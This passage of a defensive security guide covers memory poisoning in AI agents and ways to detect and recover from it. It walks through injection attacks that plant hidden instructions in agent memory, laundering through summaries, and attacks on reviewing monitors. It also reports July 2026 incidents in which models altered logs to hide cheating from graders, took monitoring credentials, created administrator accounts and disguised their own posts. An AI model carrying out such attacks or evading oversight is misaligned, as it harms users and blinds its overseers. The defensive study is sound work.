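Microsoft counted attempts and did not measure how many worked. The effect varied between assistants and over time, and Microsoft could no longer reproduce several of the reported behaviours. A biased recommendation is also less harmful than a wrongful payment. But an assistant that has learned to treat a site as reliable may treat strangers' comments there as reliable too, so a company's advertising could make a later attack by someone else more effective.

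Criminal use appears to be rarer. Researchers had produced most of the known examples by November, and attackers were not yet using the method broadly, according to *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* (O'Flaherty, 2026). The article describes customer service agents as especially exposed.

### Why ending the session or asking the user is not enough

Ending a session does not clear an agent's persistent memory, and neither do the usual steps for securing a compromised account. *CoSnitch* (2026), by the security company Varonis, describes a flaw in Copilot Personal, Microsoft's consumer assistant, that let a web page plant instructions in Copilot's memory when a user asked for a summary of the page. The instructions survived password changes, the revocation of all sessions and re-enrolment of the device. Those measures block an intruder's access to an account, which the attacker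 no longer needed once the instructions were in memory. Microsoft released patches in August 2026, and Varonis saw no sign that anyone had exploited the flaw.

A user's reply can be poor evidence of consent. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*, by security researcher Johann Rehberger, describes a case in which a user asked Microsoft 365 Copilot to summarise a document containing hidden instructions. The summary ended with an ordinary question about whether the information was helpful. Answering either "yes" or "no" triggered a hidden write to memory that the user had not agreed to. Microsoft fixed this in December 2025.

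A clearer question that shows the exact note and its source would prevent that trick, but someone suitable still has to answer it. Microsoft (2026) noted in June that memory writes usually happen apart from the user's interaction, which disrupts normal human review. When the refund agent works overnight, the only other person in the exchange is the customer, who may be the attacker. An employee could review new notes in the morning, but "This kettle: full refund for any complaint" looks like a rule a colleague might have made.

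Asking the agent afterwards what it did can help users detect an attack, but it is too late to stop the agent from saving a false memory. Zhang and colleagues repeated their foreground tests with a user who asked the agent to report what it had checked and done. On OpenClaw with GPT-5.4, the share of attacks that succeeded without detection fell from 75.0% to 1.8%. The agent still saved the false memory in 67.9% of cases, so the user would have had to read the report, recognise the problem and delete the entry. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the agent's report revealed the attack in only three-quarters of cases.

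An agent may keep acting on a harmful note even after someone promptly deletes it. By Friday, the shop's memory could also hold a record of Thursday's refund and the satisfied customer's rating. If an employee removes only Monday's note, that record can still lead the agent to refund the next scratched lid. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* describes a similar loop in agents that write their own skills, where the agent treats each step that finished without an error as validated and builds later versions on it.

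## Setting boundaries on memory and what they cost

An agent without persistent memory can't carry a false note from one session to the next. The refund agent could work that way, because the order database holds the facts of each case and the shop's written rules set out what customers are owed. Only small conveniences would be lost, such as knowing that a customer prefers store credit. An assistant that manages someone's email for months would be much less useful without memory, so its operator will probably want to keep memory and restrict it.

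### Separate stores and the caller's role

The shop could give each customer a separate store, which the harness selects using the customer's verified account. The false refund rule in Monday's email would then go only into the sender's store and wouldn't affect Thursday's customer. This blocks attacks like MINJA, which depend on a store that users share. It doesn't stop a customer from planting "approved for refunds without a return" in their own store and using it next month. The agent also stops learning across customers, so it could handle fifty complaints about crushed boxes without linking them to one courier. Separate stores for each task have a similar tradeoff. A note saved while planning a sale can't influence a refund, but the agent has to relearn anything that both tasks need.

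An agent that serves a whole team usually needs some shared memory. Microsoft warns that shared memory can turn the agent into a confused deputy, because a user with little access can teach it something that later influences a session with more access. Suppose a trainee, who may refund up to £20, tells a shop's agent that wholesale customers never have to return goods, and the agent saves this to shared memory. The next day a manager, who may refund up to £5,000, asks the agent to clear the wholesale complaints. The agent then issues refunds above the trainee's £20 limit without checking that the goods were returned.

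Under Microsoft's rule, the caller's role determines which memory a session can read or change and which tools and credentials it can use. The platform applies the role before the model starts reasoning. Readers can only observe the agent, while users can chat with it but can't modify shared behaviour. Operators can manage what is shared, and administrators can approve or delegate high-privilege actions. The platform may narrow the caller's authority, but the agent must never widen it. Under this rule, the trainee's advice would not enter shared memory.

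A role identifies who is asking, but someone else may have written the text the model is reading. If the manager asks for a summary of a supplier's web page, the manager's session can write to shared memory while the model reads text from an outsider. At night, no employee is calling the refund agent, so it has no employee role to apply. The shop should then treat the customer as the caller and block changes to anything other customers' cases depend on.

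### Filters that check each note before storage

The shop could instead let the agent write freely and have software reject suspicious notes. Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *MemPoison*, tested this approach and several others on 1,227 cases. In each case, an attacker plants content through a user's message, a tool result or another agent. A later question then shows whether the agent gives the attacker's answer. The cases have three levels:

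- **Level 1** uses a single false record, such as a claim that the company's production service has moved to the attacker's web address.
- **Level 2** splits the claim into records that look harmless alone. One mentions that the company has two environments, another that the new one is faster, and a third gives the attacker's address for it.
- **Level 3** plants a record that does nothing until a particular situation arises, such as an instruction to copy an outside address on the monthly financial report.

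The tests covered ten models and three kinds of store. The agents answered 94.4% of questions correctly when there was no planted record. With a planted record and no defence, they gave the attacker's answer in 62.6% of cases. The table shows how often they gave the attacker's answer at each level under some of the defences.

| Defence | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4% | 51.7% | 76.7% |
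| Favouring reliable sources when retrieving notes | 43.7% | 17.0% | 71.8% |
| Filtering out unusual notes | 41.1% | 20.4% | 54.1% |
| Checking new notes for consistency before storage | 4.8% | 22.5% | 27.8% |
| Having a language model judge each note before storage | 12.1% | 22.4% | 19.2% |
| A combination of retrieval weighting, anomaly filtering and write-time checks | 3.9% | 11.6% | 14.2% |

The consistency check works well on an openly false record but much less well on the other levels, because it assesses a note before the harmful combination or situation exists. Favouring reliable sources helps at level 2 because the attack needs the agent to retrieve several fragments together, and losing one can make it fail. When the agent did retrieve them all, it gave the answer the attacker wanted 83.6% of the time under write-time defences. Even the combined defence let about one in seven level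 3 attacks through.

Monday's note is a level 1 attack, and a consistency check that compared it with the shop's written rules could catch it. An attacker could avoid the contradiction by planting one note saying that the kettle has a new lid supplier and another saying that this supplier's lids are under recall. If the shop refunds recalled products in full, the two notes together have the same effect as the false rule.

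All the defences in the table kept accuracy on unpoisoned questions at around 94%. That is a weak measure of their drawbacks, because it gives little indication of whether a filter would reject a true change. When the shop changes its refund rule, the new note contradicts the old ones, just as a planted note would.

### Trojan Hippo: four defences and their cost

Another approach restricts memory by where text came from, regardless of its wording. *Trojan Hippo Bench* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) tests such restrictions on a simulated email assistant. The user is trusted, and the attacker can act only by emailing the user. The attacker knows the assistant's instructions, tools and type of memory, but can't read or edit the memory directly. One email plants an instruction that stays inactive until the user mentions their finances, health, tax, legal affairs or identity documents.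 The assistant is then supposed to send the attacker the user's message by email. An attack counts as successful only if all the personal details in that message reach the attacker.

The researchers used an automated search to write the emails. In each round, a language model produced eight variants, and software tried each on the assistant and scored it. The search ran for up to 40 rounds against one combination of topic, memory and defence, and the researchers then tested the best email on new cases.

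They compared four types of memory. The first was an explicit list of facts, which the assistant updates when asked to remember something. The second was Mem0, which uses a model to extract facts and reconcile them with older ones. The third stored pieces of past conversations and retrieved those most similar to the new message. The last was a sliding window, which keeps as much of the recent conversation as fits in the context.

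The table gives results for Gemini 3.1 Pro when the user raised a sensitive topic after 100 harmless sessions. Each cell shows the attack success rate, followed by the average success rate on seven types of ordinary task.

| Defence | Explicit list | Mem0 | Stored conversations | Sliding window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% / 74% | 80% / 94% | 85% / 99% | 100% / 86% |
| Store only the user's own messages | Not applicable | 10% / 76% | 5% / 89% | 5% / 75% |
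| Store nothing after the agent reads email | 0% / 54% | 5% / 66% | 5% / 71% | 0% / 57% |
| Limit each entry to 80 characters | 85% / 59% | 20% / 79% | 30% / 89% | Not applicable |
| Label entries and block sending after untrusted content | 0% / 51% | 0% / 65% | 0% / 71% | 0% / 57% |

The attack did not weaken over the 100 sessions. Without defences, attacks on GPT-5-mini succeeded 15% of the time with the explicit list and 60% to 85% of the time with the other three. Most of the defences reduced the success rate to zero.

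The averages don't show which tasks each defence prevents. Storing only the user's messages stops the assistant from recalling its own suggestions, such as a travel plan it proposed last week. On that type of task, Gemini's success rate with stored conversations fell from 95% to 25%. If the assistant stores nothing after reading email, it can't recall anything from a session in which it opened the inbox. The 80-character limit affects tasks more evenly, but an attacker can write an instruction short enough to fit.

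Das and colleagues call the last defence the provable policy. The harness marks a session as tainted once the agent reads email or retrieves a tainted memory, and anything the agent then saves is tainted too. A tainted session can't send email. The planted instruction has to enter the context before it can work, and retrieving it blocks the sending tool, so the attack fails even if the model obeys. But the assistant also can't read an email and then reply to it without manual intervention. A refund agent starts every session with a stranger's email, so under this policy it could never answer a customer, or issue a refund if the shop applied the same block to payments.

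Resistance to the attack varies widely between models. *PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) repeated the benchmark on four others. With no defence, no attack succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.6. The attack success rate was 20% for GPT-5.4 and 80% for Kimi K2.5, both with stored conversations and with the sliding window. A low rate may partly reflect attacks that weren't tuned to the model. When Das and colleagues used emails written for GPT-5-mini against GPT-5, the success rate fell from 85% to 0% with Mem0, but only from 80% to 70% with stored conversations.

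### Refusing authority to the planted rule

A more precise label can let untrusted notes inform the agent without letting them justify serious actions. Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, proposes that a monitor outside the model set this label when the agent writes a note, based on the channel the content arrived through. For the refund agent, Monday's note might look like this:

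```
text:      This kettle: full refund for any complaint
source:    customer email, case 3981
trust:     untrusted
may:       inform the agent's replies
may not:   justify a payment
```

On Thursday, the harness retrieves the note for the customer with the scratched lid, and the model proposes refunding £38 as before. The shop now requires the remedy to come from its own rules or an employee's decision. Its rules provide a replacement lid for this fault, so only the untrusted note supports refunding £38. The harness blocks the refund, and the agent sends a lid or passes the case to an employee.

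The harness can't rely on the model to report which notes influenced it, so the firewall in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* compares details of the proposed action with the retrieved notes. If several notes might support the action, it applies the lowest trust level among them. This can block legitimate work. A courier's email about a damaged batch of kettles would also be untrusted, so the agent could not issue refunds based on it until an employee confirmed the damage. The label also doesn't prevent the model from describing a scratched lid as a broken kettle, which would qualify for a refund under the shop's real rules.

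### When a summary drops the label

Suppose a routine job on Tuesday night condenses the week's notes on kettles into "Kettle complaints: send a prepaid return label and refund in full". The harness records the agent as the source of the new note. If the shop treats its agent's notes as established practice, Thursday's £38 refund now goes through. The original source label was correct, but it wasn't carried over to the new note.

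Louck calls this laundering and describes two other ways to do it. A trusted tool can repeat an attacker's text, for example when the shop's order system returns a comment the customer typed. An attacker can also plant the same claim several times so that the copies seem to confirm one another. In tests on eight models, laundering attacks succeeded up to 68% of the time against existing types of defence.

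Louck's remedy keeps anything derived from untrusted content untrusted, however the agent rewords it. Such content can support a serious action only with two independent trusted sources or a fresh authorisation from the user for that exact action. No attack succeeded against this design, but the guarantee depends on the monitor identifying the source correctly.

*Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* shows why notes need source labels before they are summarized, and why the model must not control those labels. In its synthetic tests, filtering notes by source after an ordinary summary stopped no attacks. When the model was asked to mention sources in the note's text, attacks still succeeded at least 96.7% of the time. A gate without reliable labels blocked every attack, but it also blocked every legitimate high-risk action. With labels kept by the platform, the gate blocked the attacks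 and allowed the actions the user had confirmed. In a larger test, removing 20% of the labels let no attacks through, but only 81.4% of legitimate actions were allowed. Forging 10% of the user confirmations let 8.8% of attacks succeed.

Even an agent with no memory feature can lose track of sources. *Compaction Laundering* (2026) points out that long sessions require compaction and the summariser has to process the whole context, so there is no separate storage decision for a filter to block. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026) therefore requires that whatever authorises an action must read the user's complete original messages. It also cites an OpenAI report of a model in training that wrote prompt injections into its own summaries, so an operator can't assume that the summariser is harmless.

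Inherited labels make large summaries less useful. If the agent summarises 200 customer emails together, the whole summary is untrusted because any email could have influenced any line. The shop could summarise employees' instructions separately from customers' emails, so that the summary of the instructions remains trusted.

### Human review

An employee would probably reject a note that says "This kettle: full refund for any complaint" if it were labeled "customer email". OpenAI advises operators to review lasting effects at the end of a task, which would be a natural time to check new notes. But checking 300 notes a day at 15 seconds each would take an hour and a quarter, and the fragments of a level 2 attack would still look harmless when read one at a time.

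Jiang and colleagues move the review to the point when the agent is about to use untrusted content. In their design, a second model, which has no tools, searches the untrusted memory. The main model receives only handles, which stand for the content without revealing it. Before releasing the content or using it in a sensitive action, the harness shows a person or a checking model the exact value, its source and the user's original instruction.

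When each of the four models checked its own requests, no attack succeeded, and average success on ordinary tasks was between 83% and 93%. With a simulated user who always decided correctly, average task success was between 89% and 97%. Even when the gate approved everything, at most 10% of attacks succeeded, which suggests that much of the protection came from keeping untrusted memory away from the main model. Jiang and colleagues did not test attacks tuned to deceive the checking models.

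Approving a value in this system also approves later uses of it with the same tool, for any purpose, which a reviewer might not expect. An employee who approves a courier's address for one email has therefore approved it as the destination for later ones. The design also treats whatever the user types as trusted, which suits a personal assistant. But a refund agent's user is a customer, so the shop would need to treat those messages as untrusted and have an employee make the decisions.

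### Removing secrets and setting expiry dates

Source labels don't protect a password that an agent copies into its notes, as Microsoft's Azure agent did with a customer's credential. Microsoft concluded that the agent's note never to use the credential came too late, because it had already entered the model's context. Microsoft is piloting a filter on tool output that should also keep secrets out of memory, summaries and sub-agents' notes, but only if it recognises them. A password in an unusual format could get through, and the filter would not stop a false refund rule, which contains no secret. The filter may also make some work harder. For example, an agent investigating a failed login could not tell whether two systems held different passwords if the filter had blanked out both.

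An expiry date limits how long a harmful note can affect the agent. If the shop deletes notes after 30 days, an instruction planted in January can't affect a refund in March, but Monday's rule would still be there on Thursday. A two-day limit would delete that rule in time, but it would also remove most of what makes memory useful. The shop could instead keep customers' language preferences for a year and notes from strangers' emails for only a day. A summary should take the earliest expiry date among its sources, because otherwise each rewrite would reset the expiry date of any harmful content.

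Some memory systems reduce a note's weight over time instead of deleting it. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of persistent memory, points out that such a note remains stored and that the right query can still retrieve it. An attacker who knows the wording of a planted note could write that query.

### What deletion leaves behind

*Forget the Lineage* (Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who tells her assistant a new door code and later asks it to forget the message. By then, the assistant has written a summary of the day, stored the code as a separate fact and added a profile entry based on the summary. Deleting the message leaves all three in place. The code may also remain in the search index, unused parts of the database file and last night's backup. The researchers read the source code of mem0, the open-source version of Mem0, and found that deleting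 a memory writes its old text to a history table.

One study used long simulated conversations to test whether deleted secrets could be recovered by an attacker who later obtains every file and the current encryption keys. After ordinary deletion, the attacker recovered 70 of 71 secrets. When each memory had its own key and deleting the memory destroyed that key, 67 were still recoverable, mostly because notes derived from the deleted memories were encrypted with other keys.

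The Linera system makes the key to each derived note depend on the keys to everything the model had in its context when it wrote that note. Destroying the key to Alice's message makes every note derived from it unreadable, including copies in backups, without anyone having to find them. The attacker then recovered none of the secrets. Linera can't remove information that Alice repeated in another message or that has already left the system.

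The cost is that useful notes disappear too. If a user deletes a share *p* of all messages at random, and the model saw *f* messages when it wrote a note, then:

```
chance that the note survives = (1 − p)^f

p = 1%, f = 130:   0.99^130 ≈ 27%
p = 1%, f = 4:     0.99^4   ≈ 96%
```

In tests, deleting 1% of messages destroyed 73.0% of derived notes when the model summarised whole sessions, but 3.8% when it extracted facts from four messages at a time. The smaller notes also led to better answers. The agent can rewrite lost notes from the surviving messages, which takes one model call for each affected session or group of messages.

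An agent that no longer gives the old answer may still hold the information behind it. In *MemCut*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) planted 456 secrets in long conversations, then deleted every message that stated them and all notes derived from those messages. When the memory stored individual messages, the agent could still recover the secret through its own retrieval 57% to 60% of the time, down from over 90%. When the researchers instead gave the same model all the surviving related records, it recovered 85% to 99% of the secrets across five memory designs. Even after a model chose ten more messages to delete, 39% to 76% were still recoverable. The shop therefore can't confirm that Monday's rule is gone by asking the agent what it does about scratched lids.

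### Snapshots and restoring memory before a restart

If the shop stops its agent on Friday and restarts it with the same memory, the next scratched lid may lead to another £38 refund. The shop could instead restore a snapshot, a saved copy of the memory from a particular time. Restoring Sunday's snapshot would remove Monday's note and everything derived from it, even copies nobody had found, provided the snapshot replaced every memory store. It would also erase what the agent correctly learned during the week. To choose a clean snapshot, the shop has to know when the harmful content arrived, but the Trojan Hippo instruction could stay dormant through 100 sessions. If the shop keeps only seven nightly snapshots, all of them might contain the note.

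Snapshots also conflict with deletion. *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) describes Kumiho, a system that keeps every old version of a memory for auditing and hides outdated ones from normal retrieval. That helps an investigator, but the old versions would preserve a home address that a customer had asked the shop to erase. The shop needs a deletion date for its snapshots, and it has to reapply earlier erasure requests whenever it restores a snapshot.

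Before restarting the refund agent, the shop could take these steps:

1. **Freeze the memory.** Make every store read-only, then copy the notes, search index, history tables and retrieval logs as evidence.
2. **Work back from the harm.** List the notes the harness retrieved in Thursday's session and find the source of each. An employee should do this with ordinary search software, since another agent might follow the planted text. *SuperLocalMemory* (2026) describes a system that records which agent created each memory and every later change, so an investigator can isolate everything a compromised agent wrote.
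3. **Trace forward from the source.** Find every summary, profile and record of a past run that the agent wrote after reading Monday's email or a note based on it. Thursday's refund and its good rating belong on this list. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) proposes keeping a record of which messages each new one came from, which would make this search much easier.
4. **Remove or roll back.** If the record of sources is complete, delete the affected entries from every store and index. If it isn't, restore a snapshot from before Monday and add back only the later notes that an employee has verified.
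5. **Rebuild the summaries.** Write them again from the remaining material, with source labels, because editing out one sentence may leave its influence elsewhere in the text.
6. **Test a copy.** Connect it to a dummy payment service and submit the scratched-lid complaint in several wordings, along with a genuine broken kettle that deserves a refund. When Gao and colleagues removed the planted records from retrieval, between 88.9% and 95.7% of corrupted answers became correct, depending on the level, so removal alone doesn't guarantee normal behaviour.
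7. **Restart with read-only memory.** Let the agent save new notes only after an employee has checked its first cases.

If the shop can't establish where its notes came from, it could restart the agent with an empty memory. In the Trojan Hippo tests, having no memory reduced the Gemini email assistant's average task success to 18%. The refund agent would lose far less, since it could still look up every order and read the shop's rules.

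## Monitoring agents and deciding when to step in

The shop can trace Thursday's wrongful refund to Monday's email only if its systems recorded which notes the agent had read. Rerunning the complaint may not reveal the cause, because a model can respond differently to the same text. Participants at a NIST workshop in May 2026 discussed this difficulty for investigators, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*.

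### What to record, and where

Suppose Thursday's customer with the scratched lid placed order 4630. A usable record of the refund would let someone answer seven questions, and it would need data from several systems.

| Question | Entry for Thursday's refund | System that makes the entry |
|---|---|---|
| Who asked? | The verified customer for order 4630, in case 4060 | Ticketing system |
| Which agent, on which task? | Refund agent, run 812, handling case 4060 | Authorisation server |
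| What did it read from memory? | Note 77, saved during case 3981 | Memory store |
| Which tool did it call, on what? | The refund tool, for £38 on order 4630 | Harness |
| What did the policy decide? | Permitted, under version 12 of the policy | Policy checker |
| What happened? | £38 paid at 10:03 | Payment service |
| What did it save to memory? | Note 91, describing the refund | Memory store |

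An employee can trace the payment to run 812, then to note 77, and then to case 3981 and the hostile email. If the memory store didn't log reads, the employee would find only an innocent complaint and a refund that the policy allowed. Every system also has to attach the run number to its log entries. Otherwise the employee must match them by time and amount, which is slow when the agent handles several complaints at once.

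The October practices from NIST, NSA and CISA recommend that organisations also keep a record of refused calls, National Law Review reports. If a hidden instruction makes the agent attempt a refund on order 5203, the policy blocks the call, so nothing reaches the payment ledger and the refusal may be the only trace of the attack.

Many operators hold only part of this record. *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) notes that several companies may each have a piece of it and not share it. If the shop's provider also hosts the harness, the provider has the tool calls and the shop has the payment ledger. A March 2026 NIST report also found fragmented logs and no widely accepted standards for monitoring tools, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Report Examines Barriers to Monitoring AI Systems*. Such a shop should settle in its contract which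 logs it can get and how quickly.

A company also has to decide how long to keep its own logs. A Mitiga co-founder warns in TechRadar that companies typically keep audit logs for 90 days, which may be too short. He says OpenAI notified Australia of a breach by its agents 84 days after it happened. A victim with 90-day logs would have had six days to save the evidence. Google took roughly four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached three companies, and 90-day logs would have been gone by then.

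### Keeping the record out of the agent's reach

An agent that can edit its own log can hide what it did, and some models have tried. When OpenAI investigated the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, it found that models had sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs and message logs to hide cheating from an automated grader. None of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors relied on. In the UK AI Security Institute's incident the same month, an agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless after a member of the public questioned its code (AISI, *Incident Report*, 2026).

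The shop can prevent most of this by having each system send its entries to storage that accepts additions but no changes or deletions. AWS and the SANS Institute recommend such storage for every prompt, tool call and response, according to Help Net Security. Neither the agent's own credentials nor any others it might find should give it access to that storage. During the activity that finally alerted OpenAI, agents had obtained credentials belonging to the company's security monitoring tool.

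This kind of storage preserves false entries as well as true ones. If an attacker took over the harness, it could log a £38 refund while requesting £380. The payment service's own entry would reveal the difference, so it is worth having software compare the two records every few minutes.

### Rules, normal behaviour and reviewing models

A fixed rule raises an alarm whenever a particular event occurs, such as an attempted refund outside the agent's task. It takes very little computing power to run, and an employee can see at once why it fired. One useful kind of rule uses a canary, which is a fake record. The shop adds an invented customer, "Mrs Ellery Quill", to its order database and raises an alarm if anyone looks her up. No real complaint will concern her, so any lookup means that something has gone wrong. The October practices recommend canaries for finding agents that have gained access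 beyond their limits.

Rules only detect problems that somebody thought of in advance. A second method compares the agent's current behaviour with its usual behaviour, for example how many refunds it issues an hour, which tools it calls and in what order. This can reveal problems nobody predicted, but it can also raise a false alarm when the agent is just busier than usual.

The third method is to have another model review the agent's actions. That model could flag a full refund for a scratched lid as unjustified, which neither a count of refunds nor the shop's policy would reveal. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits this kind of system with finding the July break-in. Language models sorted through the company's security data, and the connection between several signals exposed the intruder.

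After the incident, OpenAI extended its use of reviewing models to training runs and evaluations of its frontier models. The reviewing models read the agent's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. The chain of thought was good evidence in July because it very openly described the models' attempts to deceive graders. An operator may not have access to a provider's reasoning text, and later models may not disclose as much in theirs.

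A reviewing model reads untrusted text, so an attacker can target it too. The hidden line in a customer's email might say that the fraud team has already cleared this refund and that reviewers should mark it safe. The October practices advise operators to assume that an agent's output may contain an attack on the monitor, and to test monitors with people and models playing the attacker. They also recommend having a person check the key facts in an investigation and getting a second opinion on them from a model outside the agent's family.

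### From an alert to a full stop

How strongly the shop responds should depend on how good the evidence is and how much harm a mistake would do. Suppose the refund agent averages four refunds an hour, day and night. If complaints arrive independently of one another, it will issue eleven or more in about 0.3% of hours, or roughly twice a month. An alert at eleven would therefore give an employee about two needless checks a month, which is little extra work. The agent would practically never reach twenty by chance, so the automatic pause suggested earlier is safe at that level.

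Real complaints sometimes arrive together. If a lorry accident damaged a pallet of kettles, twenty honest customers might write within the hour. The pause would delay their refunds until an employee had checked the complaints, and the shop could accept that delay.

As a step between an alert and a pause, the shop can reduce the agent's permissions. If the agent reaches eleven refunds an hour, the payment service might lower its refund limit from £50 to £10, so that small refunds continue and larger ones wait for a person. A full stop suits events with no innocent explanation, such as a lookup of Mrs Quill or the use of a credential the agent was never given. Under the SANS and AWS guidance, when an agent crosses a threshold, a "circuit breaker" suspends it without first asking a person to confirm. The stated reason is that an agent shown a warning won't pause to reconsider as a person might.

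A patient attacker could still go unnoticed. One extra refund every four hours would add about 180 refunds a month but raise alerts only from about two a month to three. The shop would also need a check that covers a longer period, such as comparing each week's refunds with the number of kettles customers returned.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose the shop handles 10,000 complaints a month and ten of them lead the agent to do something harmful. A reviewing model catches 90% of the harmful cases and wrongly flags 2% of the others.

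```
real alarms    = 10 × 90%      = 9
false alarms   = 9,990 × 2%    ≈ 200

share of alarms that are real  = 9 / 209 ≈ 4%
```

The monitor classifies nearly 98% of all complaints correctly, but an employee who reviews its alarms will find about 22 false ones for each real one, because harmless complaints outnumber harmful ones by 999 to 1.

The same monitor would look excellent in a test where misbehaviour is common. At the UK AI Security Institute, agents acted outside their task in 10 of 122 runs. On those 122 runs, the monitor would raise nine real alarms and about two false ones, so about four in five alarms would be real. A vendor's figures from such a test are unlikely to hold in ordinary work.

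The damage from false alarms depends on what each alarm triggers. If each alarm only holds one refund until morning, 200 honest customers a month wait a few hours. If each alarm halts the agent, the shop needlessly stops it almost seven times a day. Staff also stop paying attention to frequent alarms. Srikumar and Nguyen report that analysts in company security centres face thousands of alerts a day, that 71% experience burnout, and that they routinely miss critical signals.

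A second, more careful check can remove many of the false alarms. If it dismisses 95% of them and keeps 90% of the real ones, about ten false alarms and eight real ones remain, so nearly half of the alarms the employee sees are real. However, the two checks together miss 19% of harmful cases, compared with 10% for the first check alone. These figures hold only if the two checks make unrelated mistakes, which may not be true of two models from the same family.

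Checking in two stages also saves money. According to Srikumar and Nguyen, Anthropic's classifiers for detecting policy violations once added 23% to computing costs. The company cut this to about 1% by running a light check on all traffic and the expensive analysis only on the small share that looked risky.

### Thirty days of normal behaviour

A company must know how its agents usually behave before it can recognise unusual behaviour. SANS and AWS guidance recommends starting with the highest-risk agents and collecting at least 30 days of data before tuning detection rules, Help Net Security reports. Detection systems trained on human users are a poor substitute for this data because they can mistake normal agent activity, such as starting dozens of processes at once, for an intrusion.

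Under this advice, the riskiest agents run for a month with untuned alarms. During that month the shop has to depend on its default-deny policy and spending limits, which don't require past data. It could also limit the agent to writing drafts that an employee issues by hand, which would produce most of the same data at less risk.

A thirty-day baseline can also be misleading. A shop that collects its data in October will get many false alarms in January, when people return their presents. It is worse if an agent misbehaves throughout the month, because the misbehaviour then becomes part of the baseline. OpenAI's agents had been leaving each other messages since May, so a baseline from June would have included those messages. Somebody should read a sample of the runs before accepting them as normal.

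### Two incidents by the clock

Two incidents in July 2026 allow a comparison of monitoring and response times. Both happened during tests of models' hacking ability. For its test, OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that its products use to block dangerous cyber work. AISI had done the same and had also given its agents open internet access. The incidents are therefore weak evidence of how often a customer's agent would misbehave. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, the software and instructions it uses in production cut the models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

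| | OpenAI's evaluation | AISI's evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful activity outside | 11–13 July, in Hugging Face's production systems | 25–28 July, on the public internet |
| Alert that led to the stop | 19 July, 12:03 UTC | Morning of 28 July |
| Delay before that alert | About 8 days | About 3 days |
| Response | Responders began ending runs after 5½ hours and had blocked new ones by 20 July | All runs ended and machines isolated within an hour |
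| What raised the alert | Unusual calls to identity services inside OpenAI | Data leaving through Tor, an anonymity network |

OpenAI's monitoring never detected the attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face found the intruder and disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the break-in had affected its data. The alert on 19 July concerned later activity in OpenAI's own systems. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI then asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials it had found, learned that Hugging Face had already done so, and realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident.

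OpenAI had received earlier warnings. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the unauthorised message board and reaching the internet when it should not have. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, which responders traced to the same hacking evaluation. The staff on call advised that the run did not need to be stopped. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken control of an internal service. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and repaired the flaw. The company resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet on 8 July.

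The agents were not stopped for good until 22 days after the June alert. The delay came more from how people interpreted the data than from missing data. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not appreciate in early July that the agents were communicating, or what that meant. The repair addressed one flaw in one service, while agents with the same tendencies returned to the same kind of task.

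AISI handled its alert much better than OpenAI did. Its staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, found that it had proposed malicious code to a public software project, and stopped every related evaluation. Their job was also easier, because they were dealing with one evaluation of 122 runs and the agents had not attacked the institute's own systems, while OpenAI's responders had to remove 22 administrator accounts that agents had created.

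However, the one-hour figure starts at the alert, and by then the agents had been acting outside their task for about three days. AISI's general security monitoring caught the transfer. AISI had no monitoring built to watch the evaluation as it ran, and says such monitoring could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner. Before the alert, the main protection was a volunteer who maintained the software project and refused the code. AISI is now adding real-time monitoring and says it will require a justification for each evaluation's internet access.

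OpenAI estimates that its new reviewing models would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible given how openly the agents reasoned, but OpenAI made the estimate after it knew what to look for. An earlier page would have helped only if somebody had acted on it, and in June staff had judged that an alert didn't require a stop. The 30-minute pause rule described earlier addresses that weakness more directly. OpenAI is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically when nobody answers the page, which an organization with no night staff would need even more.

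An agent that can't finish its task is a greater risk. Both reports describe this warning sign, which an ordinary operator could watch for. In OpenAI's test, 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among the 198, out of 898, that no model had ever solved. Agents allowed to work for longer were also more likely to join in. AISI found that faulty instructions had led some agents to believe there was no solution within the rules, though others misbehaved when there was one. In ToolPrivBench, temporary errors similarly pushed agents towards more powerful tools. If the order lookup fails three times, the shop's harness should hand the complaint to an employee instead of letting the agent keep looking for a way to finish.

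### The October 2026 practices

On 16 October, NIST, NSA and CISA published their ten voluntary practices, which cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. According to The Vanguard USA, CISA says the practices are aimed particularly at unreleased agents with reduced safeguards. That description fits the July incidents closely and the refund agent only loosely, but several of the practices would help a shop as well as a laboratory.

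One option is a shutdown policy that covers monitor outages and tampering as well as misbehaviour. A broken monitor raises no alarms, so on a dashboard it looks the same as a working monitor with nothing to report. The shop could have a test program attempt a forbidden refund every hour and check that an alert arrives. If none did, the payment service would stop accepting the agent's refunds until somebody repaired the monitor, but the agent could still answer questions about deliveries. The drawback is that anyone who can disrupt the monitor can also stop the refunds, but that is better than letting payments continue unmonitored.

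Under the practices, operators should also shut down affected runs automatically, pause similar agents and check whether those agents were involved. Taking these steps on 5 July would have stopped OpenAI's other agents from continuing while responders worked on the damaged service.

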